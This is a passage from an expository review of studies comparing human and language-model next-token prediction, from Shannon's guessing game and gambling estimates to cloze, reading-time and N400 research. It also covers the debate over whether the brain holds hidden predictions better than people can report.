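Roger, who ran the perplexity experiment, later commented online that the original results were slightly overstated. Extra analyses requested by reviewers had shown him how much players struggled with tokens and with fine-grained probabilities. He seems to have dropped the claim that GPT-2-small is clearly better than people, but he remained confident in the safer claim that the smallest models in practical use, with between one and two billion parameters, beat people easily. Current chatbots are far larger, so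 the uncertainty about GPT-2-small doesn't affect how people compare with them.

### Shannon's guessing game

Long before language models could compete, researchers used people as the best available predictors of text. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wanted to know the entropy of English, which is the average surprisal per letter for a perfect predictor. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), he reasoned that anyone who speaks a language implicitly knows an enormous amount about its statistics, and that a guessing game could reveal this knowledge.

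The player guessed the next letter of a passage, with the space counted as a 27th letter, and kept guessing until correct. In one passage of 102 letters, the player got 79 on the first try and 8 on the second. Only 8 letters took more than five tries. Mistakes were most common at the beginnings of words and syllables, where more continuations were possible.

Shannon's main experiment used passages from a biography of Thomas Jefferson, and the player could consult a dictionary and tables of letter frequencies. With 100 preceding letters, the player's first guess was right 80 times out of 100. Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii report in *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment* (2019) that the only player was Shannon's wife, Mary. Shannon thanks both her and a colleague, B. M. Oliver, for help with the experiments.

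The step from guesses to entropy uses a thought experiment. Suppose the player had an identical twin who would make exactly the same guesses. Someone could send the twin only the number of tries each letter took, such as 1, 1, 5, 1, and the twin could recover the whole text by guessing along. The list of numbers therefore contains all the information in the text. If q_i is the share of letters that took i tries, the entropy H in bits per letter lies between two bounds:

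Σ_i i · (q_i − q_(i+1)) · log₂ i ≤ H ≤ −Σ_i q_i · log₂ q_i

The upper bound is the entropy the list would have if each number were independent of the rest. Any pattern among the numbers would make the text more predictable and lower the true value. The lower bound comes from the most predictable kind of text that could have produced these guesses. Shannon proved the lower bound only for a perfect guesser, but argued from rough calculations that it should hold for people too.

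With 100 letters of context, the bounds were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. Shannon warned that these bounds contain considerable sampling error, and that newspapers, scientific writing and poetry are generally harder to guess.

The player in this game only ranks the letters. The probabilities come afterward, from counting how often each rank was right, so a player who predicts letters well but can't estimate percentages is at no disadvantage. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) stresses that a player tries to name the right letter, whereas a language model has to estimate its probability, which is why Shannon could derive bounds but not a direct estimate.

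Buck and colleagues converted Shannon's bounds to tokens in their original post. At an average of 4.5 characters per token, 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character corresponds to a perplexity between about 7 and 60, which is lower than their own estimate for people. They suggested that their players were poorly calibrated, that the buttons were too coarse, and that Shannon's helpers may have been more skilled or better practiced. The two experiments also used different text. Only the upper bound describes what a person's guesses achieved, since the lower bound is a limit on how predictable English could be for anyone.

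### Betting on letters

In *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, Cover and King (1978) had players bet on the next letter, to get probabilities from them as well as rankings. Players divided all their capital among the 27 possible letters. The bet on the correct letter paid 27 times the stake, and the player lost the rest. A player who put half their capital on the correct letter would therefore have 13.5 times their previous capital for the next bet.

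If b_i is the share of the capital on the correct letter in round i, a player who starts with one dollar has 27ⁿ · b_1 · b_2 · … · b_n dollars after n letters. Call this amount S_n. Cover and King's estimate is

H = (1 − (1/n) · log₂₇ S_n) · log₂ 27

Substituting the first expression into the second gives −(1/n) Σ log₂ b_i, the average surprisal of the bets. The game therefore measures for a person the same quantity that training minimizes for a language model, but with letters instead of tokens. The most profitable strategy in the long run is to bet on each letter in proportion to its probability. A player who bets everything on one letter and is wrong has nothing left.

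Ren and colleagues give individual results of 1.29 to 1.90 bits per letter for the twelve people who bet on 75 letters from the Jefferson biography. Two people who bet on 220 letters from a psychology book scored 1.26 and 1.30. Kontoyiannis quotes a narrower range for the whole study, 1.25 to 1.35 bits, which leaves out the players who did much worse. At the same 4.5 characters per token, the range from 1.29 to 1.90 corresponds to perplexities from about 56 to 375. The conversion is crude, but it suggests that the token game's complicated design was not the only reason for the high perplexity in that game. Buck and colleagues added a note to their post saying that their estimate agrees with those made after Shannon's.

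Betting, like the token game, penalizes people who are bad at expressing confidence. It is also exhausting. Ren and colleagues tried to run it online, but most participants gave up because they had to set odds for all 27 letters every time.

### Larger tests with letters

Ren and colleagues repeated Shannon's version with 683 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The participants guessed 172,954 letters in sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. Their first guesses became steadily more accurate with more context, reaching nearly 80 percent accuracy at 100 characters, much as in Shannon's test.

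The upper bound was about 1.4 bits per character for all participants and 1.22 for the 1,000 best sessions. The researchers also repeatedly drew small samples from their data and found that a test the size of Shannon's could easily have given any result from 1.12 to 1.47, and that such small tests tend to give results that are too low.

They compared this with a 2019 transformer that reached 1.08 bits per character on Wikipedia text. The model had several hundred characters of context, the people had at most about 100, and the texts were different, so this comparison alone would be weak evidence about whether people or models are better at predicting text.

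*Entropy of Ukrainian* (Lavreniuk, Mudryi and Chaklosh, January 2026) tested people and language models on the same sentences from recent news articles. The 184 volunteers guessed letters after seeing the first 70 characters of each sentence. The articles were published after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorized them.

After the researchers removed suspiciously good sessions, the volunteers' upper bound was 1.83 bits per character. When they also removed the worst 65 percent of the remaining sessions, it fell to 1.20. Gemma-3, a family of open models from Google, scored 0.98 with one billion parameters and 0.72 with 27 billion.

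The human figure depends heavily on how many sessions the researchers discard. Keeping only the best tenth would give 0.33, far better than any of the models, but luck and easy sentences probably explain much of that score. Lavreniuk and colleagues chose a strict cutoff because unpaid volunteers may not have tried hard, and some participants reported that they could look the sentences up online. The researchers also calculated people's scores from the number of tries, which gives only an upper bound, and the models' scores from their probabilities. Scoring the models by the number of tries as well would have made the comparison cleaner. Still, even the small Gemma model beat the best third of human sessions.

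*Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) tests language models, but not people, on Shannon's game. The results show structure in English over distances much longer than 100 characters, which is about where Shannon thought the uncertainty about the next letter leveled off. People who see only a line or two of text cannot use that structure, and it is unclear how much of it they could use if they had read the whole document.

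### Tests with whole words

Tests with whole words avoid the problem of unfamiliar tokens, but they don't all define success the same way. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) compares models of several sizes with people's completions of 3,085 sentence beginnings, such as "He hated bees and feared encountering a". Success there means predicting what other people would write. A model can do this poorly even if it predicts real text better than people do.

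Researchers now largely take for granted that language models predict the next token in real text better than people do. Oh and Linzen's review *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025 preprint) points out that the models' probabilities may rest on long-term and short-term memory far better than a person's.

In one experiment, however, people listening to a story predicted its words more accurately than language models did. Botch and Finn (2024), in *Human predictions of spoken language are more accurate*, had 300 people predict words in a story that they either heard or read. The listeners were also more accurate than the readers, whose predictions were more similar to the models'. A speaker's rhythm and emphasis may carry information about the next word that a transcript leaves out.

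However, Botch and Finn left common function words and names out of this experiment, and chose the remaining words partly by whether GPT-2 XL had predicted them correctly. A model's accuracy on such a selection depends on how many of its failures the researchers included, so the listeners' lead does not carry over to ordinary text. The comparison between listeners and readers is more informative because both groups responded to the same words. It suggests that people predict better when they hear language than when they read it on a screen.

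## Whether the guessing game is a fair test of the brain

People might predict text better than their guesses suggest. Commenters argued about this after Buck and colleagues posted their results online. One commenter, Jacob, thought the games mostly tested how well people could play an unfamiliar game. He believed the brain's own predictions were at least as good as those of the language models of the time, and perhaps much better. Others replied that only the guesses matter in practice, or that Jacob had no good evidence for these hidden predictions.

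### What the game adds to the task

A language model receives the tokens directly and was trained on exactly this task. A human player has to read a screen, work out what they expect, turn that into an answer, and type or click it. Jacob thought the brain's language areas probably compute something like next-word probabilities, but in a compressed form that people can't easily access consciously.

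He asked readers to imagine connecting GPT-3 to a robot body with a vision system and having it play the guessing game without any training. It would do terribly, because the parts that handle vision and movement would not have learned to use GPT-3's output. This would not show that GPT-3 is bad at predicting text.

The robot comparison makes the players' task look harder than it was, since they had been reading and typing for years. People also constantly practice turning language into action in conversation, and they often finish each other's sentences. Reading and typing therefore probably lowered the players' scores in the accuracy game only slightly. Turning a vague expectation into a single guess could have lowered them more.

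Suppose someone's brain correctly puts the chances of three possible next words at 50, 30 and 20 percent. If they always name the likeliest word, they will be right half the time. But if they type whichever word comes to mind, they may produce each word about as often as their brain expects it. They will then be right with probability

0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38

The brain's predictions are the same in both cases, but the score drops by 12 points. The gap was similar in the podcast game, where the most common guess among 50 people scored about 9 points higher than the average person. Such a gap would appear if people typed whatever came to mind, but also if their expectations differed and were partly wrong, because pooling guesses cancels some of the errors.

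The comparison game made the last step harder by asking for percentages. One commenter scored 747 points on the 40-question version, close to the 755 of a 12-layer model and far above the −55 of the two-layer toy network. This player usually knew which token was likelier and lost the most points by failing to distinguish 90 percent from 99 percent. Another commenter scored 175 in a game where the toy network got 921. The toy network's scores vary so much that a single game is weak evidence of anyone's ability. Still, the first player's account fits the rounding tests, in which much of the models' advantage came from fine differences in probability.

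### Practice

The players were also beginners. One commenter noted that people call AlphaGo superhuman because it beat go players who had trained for years and were the best of a large population. Nobody has trained like that to guess tokens. Another commenter suggested that months of practice might connect the brain's text predictions to the systems it uses to play the game, much as people learn to type without thinking about the keys.

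The seven people who practiced for about five hours scored no better than the rest. The same commenter proposed measuring how much accuracy each doubling of practice adds. If it added two points, which is optimistic, a player would need 13 more doublings after the first five hours to get from 30 percent to GPT-3's 56 percent. That comes to about 41,000 hours, or 20 years of full-time work. Seven people are too few to establish a learning curve, but their results make it unlikely that a little more practice would close the gap.

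Shlegeris and colleagues think it very unlikely that even the best people could beat models much larger than GPT-Neo-1.3B, partly because predicting web text sometimes requires very broad knowledge, perhaps more than a person can remember. Lack of knowledge also limits the predictions a player's brain makes but the player can't report. A player who has never heard of a company's founder can't predict the founder's surname, even unconsciously.

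### Calculators and proofreaders

A commenter named Jay argued that the conditions don't need to be equal. A calculator doesn't have to read numbers off a page, but people still use it because it is faster and more accurate than they are. If a machine does a job better through an interface that works in practice, it doesn't matter that a person would win under other rules. Another commenter pointed out that Jacob's objection would apply to almost any comparison of people with machines. AlphaGo, for example, would also have struggled if it had needed to recognize the board through a camera and move the stones with a robot arm.

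Jacob replied that arithmetic and go are different because nobody cares about guessing tokens for its own sake. The result is interesting only if it indicates something about language ability, and he thought it was a poor indicator because someone could score terribly in the game and still be an excellent proofreader.

The game shows that people can't match the models at supplying the next token, even if its interface is unfair. Jacob is right that people can have language skills the game doesn't measure, but criticizing the game can't establish his stronger claim that the brain contains predictions as good as a model's.

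### From language skills to hidden predictions

Jacob's main argument for the hidden predictions starts from the theory, central to predictive coding, that the brain learns by predicting its input. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* illustrates the theory with a tiger. Knowing that tigers pounce and bite helps the brain predict what happens when one appears, so the brain learns about tigers.

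Language models also acquire skills by learning to predict. In 2022 people were better than GPT-3 at reading, writing and mathematics, and Jacob inferred that their brains must also be better at predicting text. To estimate how much better, he proposed testing many models on a range of language tasks to work out how their scores relate to perplexity. Researchers would then give people the same tasks and find the perplexity of a model with the same scores.

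Even if the theory of learning is correct, it is not enough to support the inference. According to the theory, the brain predicts sights, sounds and other sensations. A brain could be very good at predicting a tiger but only mediocre at predicting whether a writer will call it "huge" or "enormous". One commenter asked for evidence that the brain predicts text better than GPT-3, since evidence that it predicts text at all does not show this. The commenter added that people may do mathematics in some way that has little to do with predicting text.

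Another commenter explained how a brain could be better than GPT-3 at everything that matters in a text and still have a worse perplexity. Perplexity depends on predicting what matters a lot to a reader, such as the writer's meaning and mood, but also on details that hardly matter, such as which of several equivalent phrasings the writer picks. A reader who is certain that the next sentence will report a death still has to guess between "died" and "passed away". If the two are equally likely, that guess adds one bit to the loss, as much as a 50/50 guess about whether the person survived. The brain may learn mainly what is useful to it, in which case no part of it would have a better perplexity than GPT-3.

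Buck and colleagues similarly say in their post that predicting tokens is largely guessing sentence structure and word choice, which isn't much use in most applications. They think developers train models this way because text is so cheap, even though other tasks would probably teach a model more per example.

Jacob answered that the brain can't know in advance which features will matter and has capacity to spare, so it should learn them all. He accepted that perplexity isn't necessarily the best measure. His answer may explain why people pick up some details that seem useless at first, but spare capacity doesn't make up for a lack of examples. Someone who hears or reads 50,000 words a day for 6,000 days, or about 16 years, encounters 300 million words. GPT-3 trained on about a thousand times as many tokens. As Jacob stressed, people learn language from far less text than models need, but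 that efficiency could come from ignoring details that don't affect the meaning.

### Why good writers can be bad predictors

Two formulas show exactly how writing a text differs from predicting it. Let p(x) be the share of real texts that continue with x, and q(x) the probability that a person or model gives to x. The average surprisal that training minimizes is

−Σ_x p(x) · log₂ q(x)

To judge the same person or model as a writer, one could let them write continuations according to q and ask how unusual the results would be among real texts:

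−Σ_x q(x) · log₂ p(x)

In the earlier example, where the three words have chances of 50, 30 and 20 percent, a perfect predictor has q equal to p and scores 1.49 bits on both measures. A writer who always uses the first word scores 1 bit on the second measure, which is better than the perfect predictor. This writer's surprisal on the first measure is infinite, because half of real texts continue with words that the writer never uses.

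Small prediction errors can also make a model's text read much worse than its perplexity indicates. Suppose a model predicts perfectly except that at each step it gives a total probability of 1 percent to senseless tokens. This raises its average surprisal by only about 0.015 bits per token. But if it writes 200 tokens by sampling from its own probabilities, the chance of at least one senseless token is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 percent.

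Matthew Barnett, another commenter, preferred to judge models as writers. He would call a model human-level when people can no longer reliably tell its long texts from real ones. He compared this to judging a robot that learns tennis by imitating people, which most people would do by how well it plays, not by whether it predicts an expert's next muscle movement. He also argued that people were better than the models of the time at modeling long texts, because an article written by a person resembles those on the internet, unlike a model's incoherent one.

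A commenter named Rohin objected that producing one realistic article is different from knowing how likely all other articles are. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

log P(x₁, …, x_n) = Σ_t log P(x_t | x₁, …, x_(t−1))

A model with lower surprisal on the tokens of real articles therefore also gives the whole articles a higher probability. Rohin seems right that better writing does not show better prediction, so Barnett's test can't support Jacob's inference, although it is closer to what most people want from a writing tool.

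### The inference today

Jacob's argument depended on people being better than models at most language tasks. That assumption was reasonable in 2022, but the best models now outperform most people on many tests of reading comprehension, question answering and mathematics. Anyone who accepted his reasoning then should presumably accept that, on those tasks, his method would now give the brain a worse perplexity than the models.

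It would be better to accept neither conclusion. Developers now train chatbots extensively after pretraining, for example by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. This can greatly improve a model's mathematics without improving its predictions of web text, and may make those predictions worse. Skill at useful tasks is therefore an unreliable guide to perplexity even among models, and it should be less reliable still for a brain, which learned differently. Oh and Linzen argue that better predictors have become worse at explaining how people read because the models now predict text better than readers do.

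Jacob also said that language models would score zero in the game as people play it, because they couldn't see the screen or click. That was true of GPT-3, but models can now work from screenshots and control a mouse and keyboard. Researchers could therefore run a version of his robot experiment by having a model play on the website and comparing its score with the accuracy of its own output probabilities on the same text. The difference would show how much the interface lowers the score of a model that predicts well. Researchers couldn't measure the interface's effect on people this way, because they can't read a person's internal predictions as they can a model's.

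### Competence and performance

Psychologists have long dealt with similar problems in studies of children and animals, where a failed test may reflect confusing instructions or clumsy hands. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Chaz Firestone (2020) asks researchers to take the same care when comparing people with machines, by giving both similar constraints or adapting the task to each. He calls these comparisons "species-fair". For example, image-recognition networks label some meaningless patterns as familiar objects, and people who are free to say what they see would rarely give the same labels. But when experimenters made people choose from the network's limited set of labels, they tended to choose the same label as the network, which suggests that part of the apparent difference came from the range of answers available.

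Preparation can matter as much as the range of answers. In *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?* (2022), Andrew Lampinen reexamined a finding that people handle clauses inside clauses more reliably than language models do. The people had received instructions and training, while the models got the test sentences with no preparation. When Lampinen gave large models a short prompt, with much less content than the people's training, they did better than the people had. He also reanalyzed the human data and found that people may initially have been no better than chance on the hardest sentences.

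This supports part of Jacob's complaint, because unequal preparation can reverse the result of a comparison. But a short prompt revealed the models' ability, while five hours of guessing revealed no such hidden ability in people. A model can use a prompt immediately, but people may need much longer to learn a new way of using what they know.

A model's answers can also fail to reflect what it computes. Hu and Levy showed this for questions about language by comparing models' direct probabilities with their prompted answers. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, extended the idea to analogies, reasoning problems, word prediction and judgments of grammar. In each area, models did worse when the test made more demands unrelated to the ability being tested. For word prediction, the more demanding test was to ask a model about the next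 word instead of reading its probabilities. The gap between the more and less demanding tests was largest for models with fewer parameters or less training.

A small model can answer poorly even when its output layer contains a better prediction, and researchers can detect this only because they can read that layer. The guessing game gives them no similar way to check people's predictions, so they need measurements that don't depend on what a person reports, such as reading times and brain responses.

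### What a fair comparison has to state

The claim that language models predict text better than people leaves out most of the details needed to check it. In the accuracy game, those details were as follows.

| | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Name the likeliest next token of a web page | The same |
| Interface | Read a screen and type a guess | Receive tokens; a program takes the likeliest one from the output layer |
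| Practice at this task | Up to about five hours, after a lifetime of ordinary reading | Billions of tokens |
| What the score measures | Guesses a person can produce | Guesses the output layer contains |

The two sides differ most in the last row. Researchers making a claim about usable skill can test each side through the interface it would normally use, as long as they say so. The result of the accuracy game is solid as a claim of this kind. A claim about internal information requires the best available readout for both sides. The game isn't that readout for people, so it can't establish that their brains contain worse predictions.

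Jacob suggested a different task that might suit people better. The player would read a new, unpublished story and, at each sentence or paragraph, choose the real continuation from a set that also included three or four plausible ones written by a language model. He expected people to do better at this because understanding the plot helps with long passages. The task would be closer to ordinary reading, but it would test whether people can recognize a coherent continuation rather than predict the next token, so the claim would have to change too.

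The guessing game could also be unfair to models. A model tends to write continuations to which it assigns high probability, so if the same model later has to pick out the real continuation, it will be especially likely to choose a false one instead. Researchers would need to use several models to write the false continuations, and test none of those models.

### Interpreting models that predict better than people

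Shlegeris and colleagues compared people with models because of their work on interpretability, the attempt to understand the computations inside a neural network. Chris Olah, a leading researcher in that field, had suggested that networks may become easier to understand as they approach human ability, because they learn concepts that people also use, and then harder to understand as they surpass people and develop concepts that nobody has. If even small models already surpass people at their training task, some of their internal features could represent such unfamiliar concepts. Shlegeris and colleagues draw the more modest conclusion that researchers should expect a model to hold more information about a text than they do.

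Barnett thought it misleading to call such models superhuman at language, since they wrote worse than people. One of the researchers answered that the training task is what matters for interpretability, because it determines what a model learns to represent. This seems right, but a better score doesn't necessarily require strange concepts. A model could beat people largely by knowing more names and tracking more accurately how often each phrase occurs. A researcher could understand a feature that counts phrases without being able to do the counting. The similarity between hidden states and brain recordings also suggests that many features carry information that people use, but it can't show whether anyone could understand the rest.

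Another commenter, who had played the comparison game, argued that someone who predicts text much worse than a model can't tell by watching it whether it is really trying to predict the next token or doing something that only looks similar. Researchers can measure its surprisal on any text they have, so they would notice if it predicted badly there. On other kinds of text, what the model does could differ from next-token prediction without a human observer noticing.

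## What reading times and brain responses show about unreported predictions

People read predictable words faster than unpredictable ones, and predictable words evoke a smaller N400 response in EEG recordings. Neither measurement requires people to guess the next word, so both may reveal predictions that people didn't report in the token games.

Researchers measure reading time in two main ways. In self-paced reading, each press of a button reveals the next word, and a computer records the time between presses. In eye tracking, a camera records how long the eyes rest on each word and whether they return to earlier ones.

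### From probability to reading time

In *Word predictability effects are linear, not logarithmic*, Brothers and Kuperberg (2021) used 216 sets of three sentences. Each set used the same word in all three sentences, where it was very predictable in one, somewhat predictable in another and hardly predictable in the third. One group of people supplied the next word in a cloze task, and another group read the full sentences at their own pace. A word's surprisal can be calculated from the cloze answers as it is for a language model, by taking −log₂ of the word's probability, which here is the share of people who supplied it.

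| Example, with "glasses" as the next word | Average share who supplied the word in such sentences | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| Her vision is terrible and she has to wear | 91% | 0.1 bits |
| She looks very different when she has to wear | 20% | 2.3 bits |
| Her mother was adamant that she has to wear | 1% | 6.6 bits |

According to surprisal theory, words with higher surprisal take longer to process. If the extra time is proportional to surprisal, going from the third kind of sentence to the second (4.3 bits) should save about twice as much time as going from the second to the first (2.2 bits). If reading time depends linearly on probability instead, going from the second kind to the first should save almost four times as much time as going from the third to the second, because the probability rises by 71 percentage points rather than 19.

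Brothers and Kuperberg found the second pattern and describe a simple mechanism that could produce it. Suppose each reader activates one likely word at a time and saves a fixed amount of time when that word is right. If 20 percent of readers have "glasses" in mind, the average saving is 20 percent of that amount. Average reading times would then vary smoothly with probability, even though each reader's brain contained a single guess rather than any probabilities.

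Later evidence favors surprisal. Nair and Oh (2026), in *Clozing the Gap*, analyzed four sets of reading times, including Brothers and Kuperberg's. Converting the cloze shares to surprisal made them about 60 percent more useful for explaining reading times. In 2024, Shain and colleagues also found a slowdown proportional to surprisal, using probabilities from language models and more than 2.2 million data points. On a surprisal scale, a drop in a word's probability from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 adds as much reading time as a drop from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100. The single-guess mechanism has trouble explaining this, since a reader would almost never have guessed a word with a probability of 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. So readers seem to have graded expectations, which a single answer in a guessing game cannot show.

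### What guesses leave out

Graded expectations could still be inaccurate. In *Cloze but no cigar*, Smith and Levy (2011) counted how 300 four-word sentence beginnings continued in a trillion words of web text, then asked 134 students to continue the same beginnings. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation between the two sets of probabilities was only 0.52, or 0.59 when they used a collection of books instead of web text.

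Some of the differences between the web text and the students' answers are large. After "In the winter and", the web text continued with "spring" 66 percent of the time and "summer" 4 percent of the time, but 40 percent of the students chose "spring" and 32 percent chose "summer". The most common continuation of "It usually takes the" in the web text was "form", which hardly any students wrote. About 8 percent of the students wrote "cake", which did not appear in the web counts.

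The students' answers were also spread more evenly across words than in real usage. Smith and Levy estimated that people prefer certain kinds of words, such as familiar ones, but that their answers otherwise follow the true probabilities raised to the power of 0.79 and rescaled to sum to one. This rule turns a 90/10 split between two words into about 85/15.

The students may have had accurate expectations but distorted them when they answered, since the cloze task is untimed and gave them time to reconsider. Smith and Levy tested this by having 38 other students read sentences with the same beginnings. If the distortion came only from the task, reading times should have followed real usage more closely than the guesses. Instead, the guesses helped explain reading times even after the researchers accounted for real usage, while real usage added nothing significant once they accounted for the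 guesses.

This is some of the most direct evidence against accurate hidden predictions, because readers' unreported expectations seem to share some of the errors in people's guesses. Smith and Levy call the conclusion provisional. Web text contains spam and may differ from what students usually read. With the book data, the advantage of the guesses was no longer significant after they added further controls.

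The N400 seems to give the opposite result. *So Cloze yet so Far* (Michaelov, Coulson and Bergen, 2021) used recordings from an experiment in which 334 people at nine laboratories read sentences word by word. For each sentence, 30 other people had supplied the next word. The researchers tested whether these guesses or the surprisals of eight language models better predicted the size of the N400. They left out words that nobody had guessed, to avoid putting the guesses at a disadvantage.

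GPT-3 and two models trained to fill in missing words, RoBERTa and ALBERT, predicted the N400 better than people's guesses did. Adding the guesses to a regression that already included one of these models did not significantly improve it. But GPT-2 and three older or smaller networks predicted the N400 less well than the guesses of just 30 people.

GPT-3 achieved its better fit without predicting these words better than people did. It gave them an average probability of 53 percent, while an average of 63 percent of people guessed them. Leaving out the words nobody guessed inflates the human figure somewhat.

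Michaelov and colleagues use an earlier experiment to illustrate what people's guesses can miss. After "Jack studied medicine in a university and works as a", people expect "doctor", and nobody guessed "patient" or "tenant". Yet "patient" evokes a smaller N400 than "tenant", so the brain evidently distinguishes between two words with the same cloze probability of zero. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that "patient" is more predictable, since even fairly weak language models give it a higher probability. Other researchers think that "medicine" activates related words, which would make "patient" easier to process without the brain predicting anything. Language models learn from text which words tend to occur together, so their success doesn't show which explanation is right.

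Guesses also do worse because 40 answers per word are too few to measure small probabilities. Nair and Oh tested how much this matters for reading times. GPT-2's exact probabilities explained reading times better than people's guesses did in four of six comparisons. When the researchers instead estimated GPT-2's probabilities from only as many sampled words as there were human answers, GPT-2 lost its advantage.

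Much of what the guesses seemed to miss therefore came from asking too few people. Nair and Oh also made GPT-2 ignore differences between words with similar meanings, such as "couch" and "sofa", and in another test removed rare words from its vocabulary. Both changes worsened the fit too. A person's single answer clearly leaves out a lot, but these results don't require a hidden predictor more accurate than a large group of people would be.

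### Better predictors, worse fits

If the brain made unreported predictions as accurate as a large language model's, the surprisals of large models should explain reading times especially well. Studies published between 2018 and 2021 initially supported this, finding that models that predicted text better usually also fit reading times better.

That trend reversed with larger models. In *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, Oh and Schuler (2022) tested 17 models from three families, ranging from 124 million to 66 billion parameters. They used self-paced reading times from 181 people who read short stories and eye movements from 10 people who read newspaper editorials. In each family, the smallest model fit both sets of reading times best and larger models fit them worse, although the larger models predicted the text better.

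In a second paper, *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times* (2023), Oh and Schuler varied the amount of training text. For most model sizes, the fit to reading times was best after about two billion tokens and then got worse. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that the fit to brain recordings also stops improving at around this point in training. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* shows that within a single family of models, the fit first rises as prediction improves, then falls.

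In *The Depth of a Prediction*, Riccio and Maturo (2026) looked for the decline in eight collections of English reading times, using three model families, and found it in 18 of the 24 combinations.

### Memory for training text

Oh and Schuler examined which words caused the decline. Names, other nouns and adjectives were much more predictable to larger models than to readers. On many of these words, surprisal differed by more than 2 bits between the largest and smallest models. For example, "Presley" is easy to predict after "Elvis", and larger models have learned many more such pairs.

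This also causes errors for words like "could" and "and". The regression predicts reading time by multiplying each word's surprisal by a fixed number of milliseconds per bit. Larger models have lower surprisals overall, so the regression uses a larger multiplier. But small and large models give similar surprisals to these words, so with a large model the regression predicts reading times that are too long for them.

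Oh and Linzen use the sentence "Elvis Presley was born in the city of Tupelo" to illustrate the role of knowledge. Many readers never learned this fact or have forgotten it, so they expect the name of some city and may slow down at "Tupelo." The fact probably appeared many times in a large model's training data, so the model gives "Tupelo" a high probability.

The peak at two billion tokens supports this explanation only indirectly, because training on less text changes much more than the facts a model learns. Oh and Linzen also cite a more specific test, in which researchers gave models extra training on biology and physics textbooks. A moderate amount improved the fit to the reading times of people who knew the subject, but too much made it worse. We would expect this if a model fits best when it has about as much knowledge as the reader.

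### Memory for earlier text

Models also have better access to the exact words of the current text than people do. A transformer can retrieve words from an earlier page as easily as from the previous sentence, whereas people soon forget the wording and retain mainly the meaning.

Vaidya, Turek and Huth (2023) demonstrated this difference in *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text*. They showed 100 people passages of 40 to 100 words, one word at a time, and repeated each passage up to three times without a break. About every 13 words, the participants saw the last ten words and guessed the next one. GPT-2 received the same text.

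On the first presentation of a text, people and GPT-2 tended to be accurate on the same words. For one passage, the correlation between their accuracies was 0.87, but it fell to 0.24 on the second presentation and 0.05 on the third. GPT-2 was almost perfect after a single presentation, while people improved only modestly each time.

The researchers traced GPT-2's success to attention heads in the sixth of its 12 layers that find the previous occurrence of the current word and attend to what came after it. When the researchers changed the attention in that layer to favor recent words, GPT-2 became a worse predictor, as they intended, and its accuracy on repeated passages became more like people's. This closer match also held for passages they had not used to tune the change.

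People had to guess words in this experiment, so it could have missed a memory that they were unable to express. Reading times are a better test of such a memory. Oh and Linzen cite a study in which people read a passage twice and sped up less the second time than expected if they remembered it word for word. If their brains had predicted the repeated text as well as GPT-2 does, even without their being able to report it, they would presumably have sped up more.

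Garden-path sentences, which have misleading beginnings, reveal another mismatch. In "The old man the boat", most readers first take "the old man" as a person and then get stuck, because "man" is the verb and "the old" are the people who crew the boat. Such sentences can slow readers down severely. Language models assign the critical words some extra surprisal, but far too little to explain the delay. Oh and Linzen suggest that models can keep several interpretations open at once, which people have trouble doing.

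The same may be true of deeply nested sentences, such as "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt". Readers struggle to work out who ate the malt, and surprisal again underestimates how much they slow down at the main verb.

However, more human-like memory may not be enough to explain the delay in garden-path sentences. A reader who gets stuck has to discard one interpretation and build another, which could take time regardless of how surprising the word was. The delay is therefore weaker evidence of a bad prediction than the modest speed-up on repeated text is.

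### What a poor fit implies about accuracy

All of these studies measure how hard a word is to process, and researchers have to infer the expectation behind it. A typical regression has the form

reading time = a + b · surprisal + effects of word length, frequency and so on

The regression estimates a and b from the data. If the brain's surprisal for every word were exactly half of GPT-2's, the brain would be a far better predictor, but GPT-2's surprisals would still fit perfectly, because the estimate of b would be half as large as if the two were equal. The fit therefore shows whether the same words are hard to predict for both, but not how accurately the brain predicts overall.

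A poor fit is ambiguous too. Readers may slow down at a name because they didn't expect it or because it brings to mind facts about a person. Oh and Schuler cite evidence that the second reason partly explains why names take longer to process than common nouns. If so, the brain could predict "Presley" perfectly and still spend extra time on it.

Even so, the pattern weakens Jacob's claim that the brain's hidden predictions match or exceed those of a language model. Large models predict better than small ones partly because they store more names and facts and can retrieve earlier text exactly. Their surprisals also depart most from human reading times in these areas. Anyone who maintains that the brain predicts equally well would have to explain the slow reading in each case some other way. It is simpler to suppose that readers have graded expectations but lack much of the knowledge and verbatim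 memory that make large models accurate.

### Shorter memories and softer predictions

If superhuman memory is the problem, limiting it should improve the fit. In 2022 Kuribayashi and colleagues limited language models to a few preceding words and found that their surprisals matched English and Japanese reading times better. Other researchers have improved the fit by making attention favor recent words, though Oh and Linzen note one study with a conflicting result.

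Another repair makes a model less certain. Temperature scaling divides the model's scores by a number T before converting them to probabilities, which has the same effect as this formula:

P_T(v) = P(v)^(1/T) / Σ_u P(u)^(1/T)

With a temperature of T = 2, a 90/10 split between two words becomes 75/25. Oh and Linzen report that this kind of softening also improves the fit to human data. Smith and Levy used the same operation to describe how people's guesses differ from real usage, and their exponent of 0.79 corresponds to a T of about 1.27.

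Both kinds of repair make models worse at predicting text. If the brain's expectations were as precise as a large model's, these repairs should have worsened the fit to human data.

Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, dispute the claim that larger models are less human-like. They argue that earlier studies looked only at the models' output. Researchers can get a prediction from any layer by applying the output weights directly to that layer's hidden state, skipping the remaining layers. Kuribayashi and colleagues did this with 21 models and 15 sets of human data. They found that surprisals from the inner layers of larger models fit the human data at least as well as those from smaller models.

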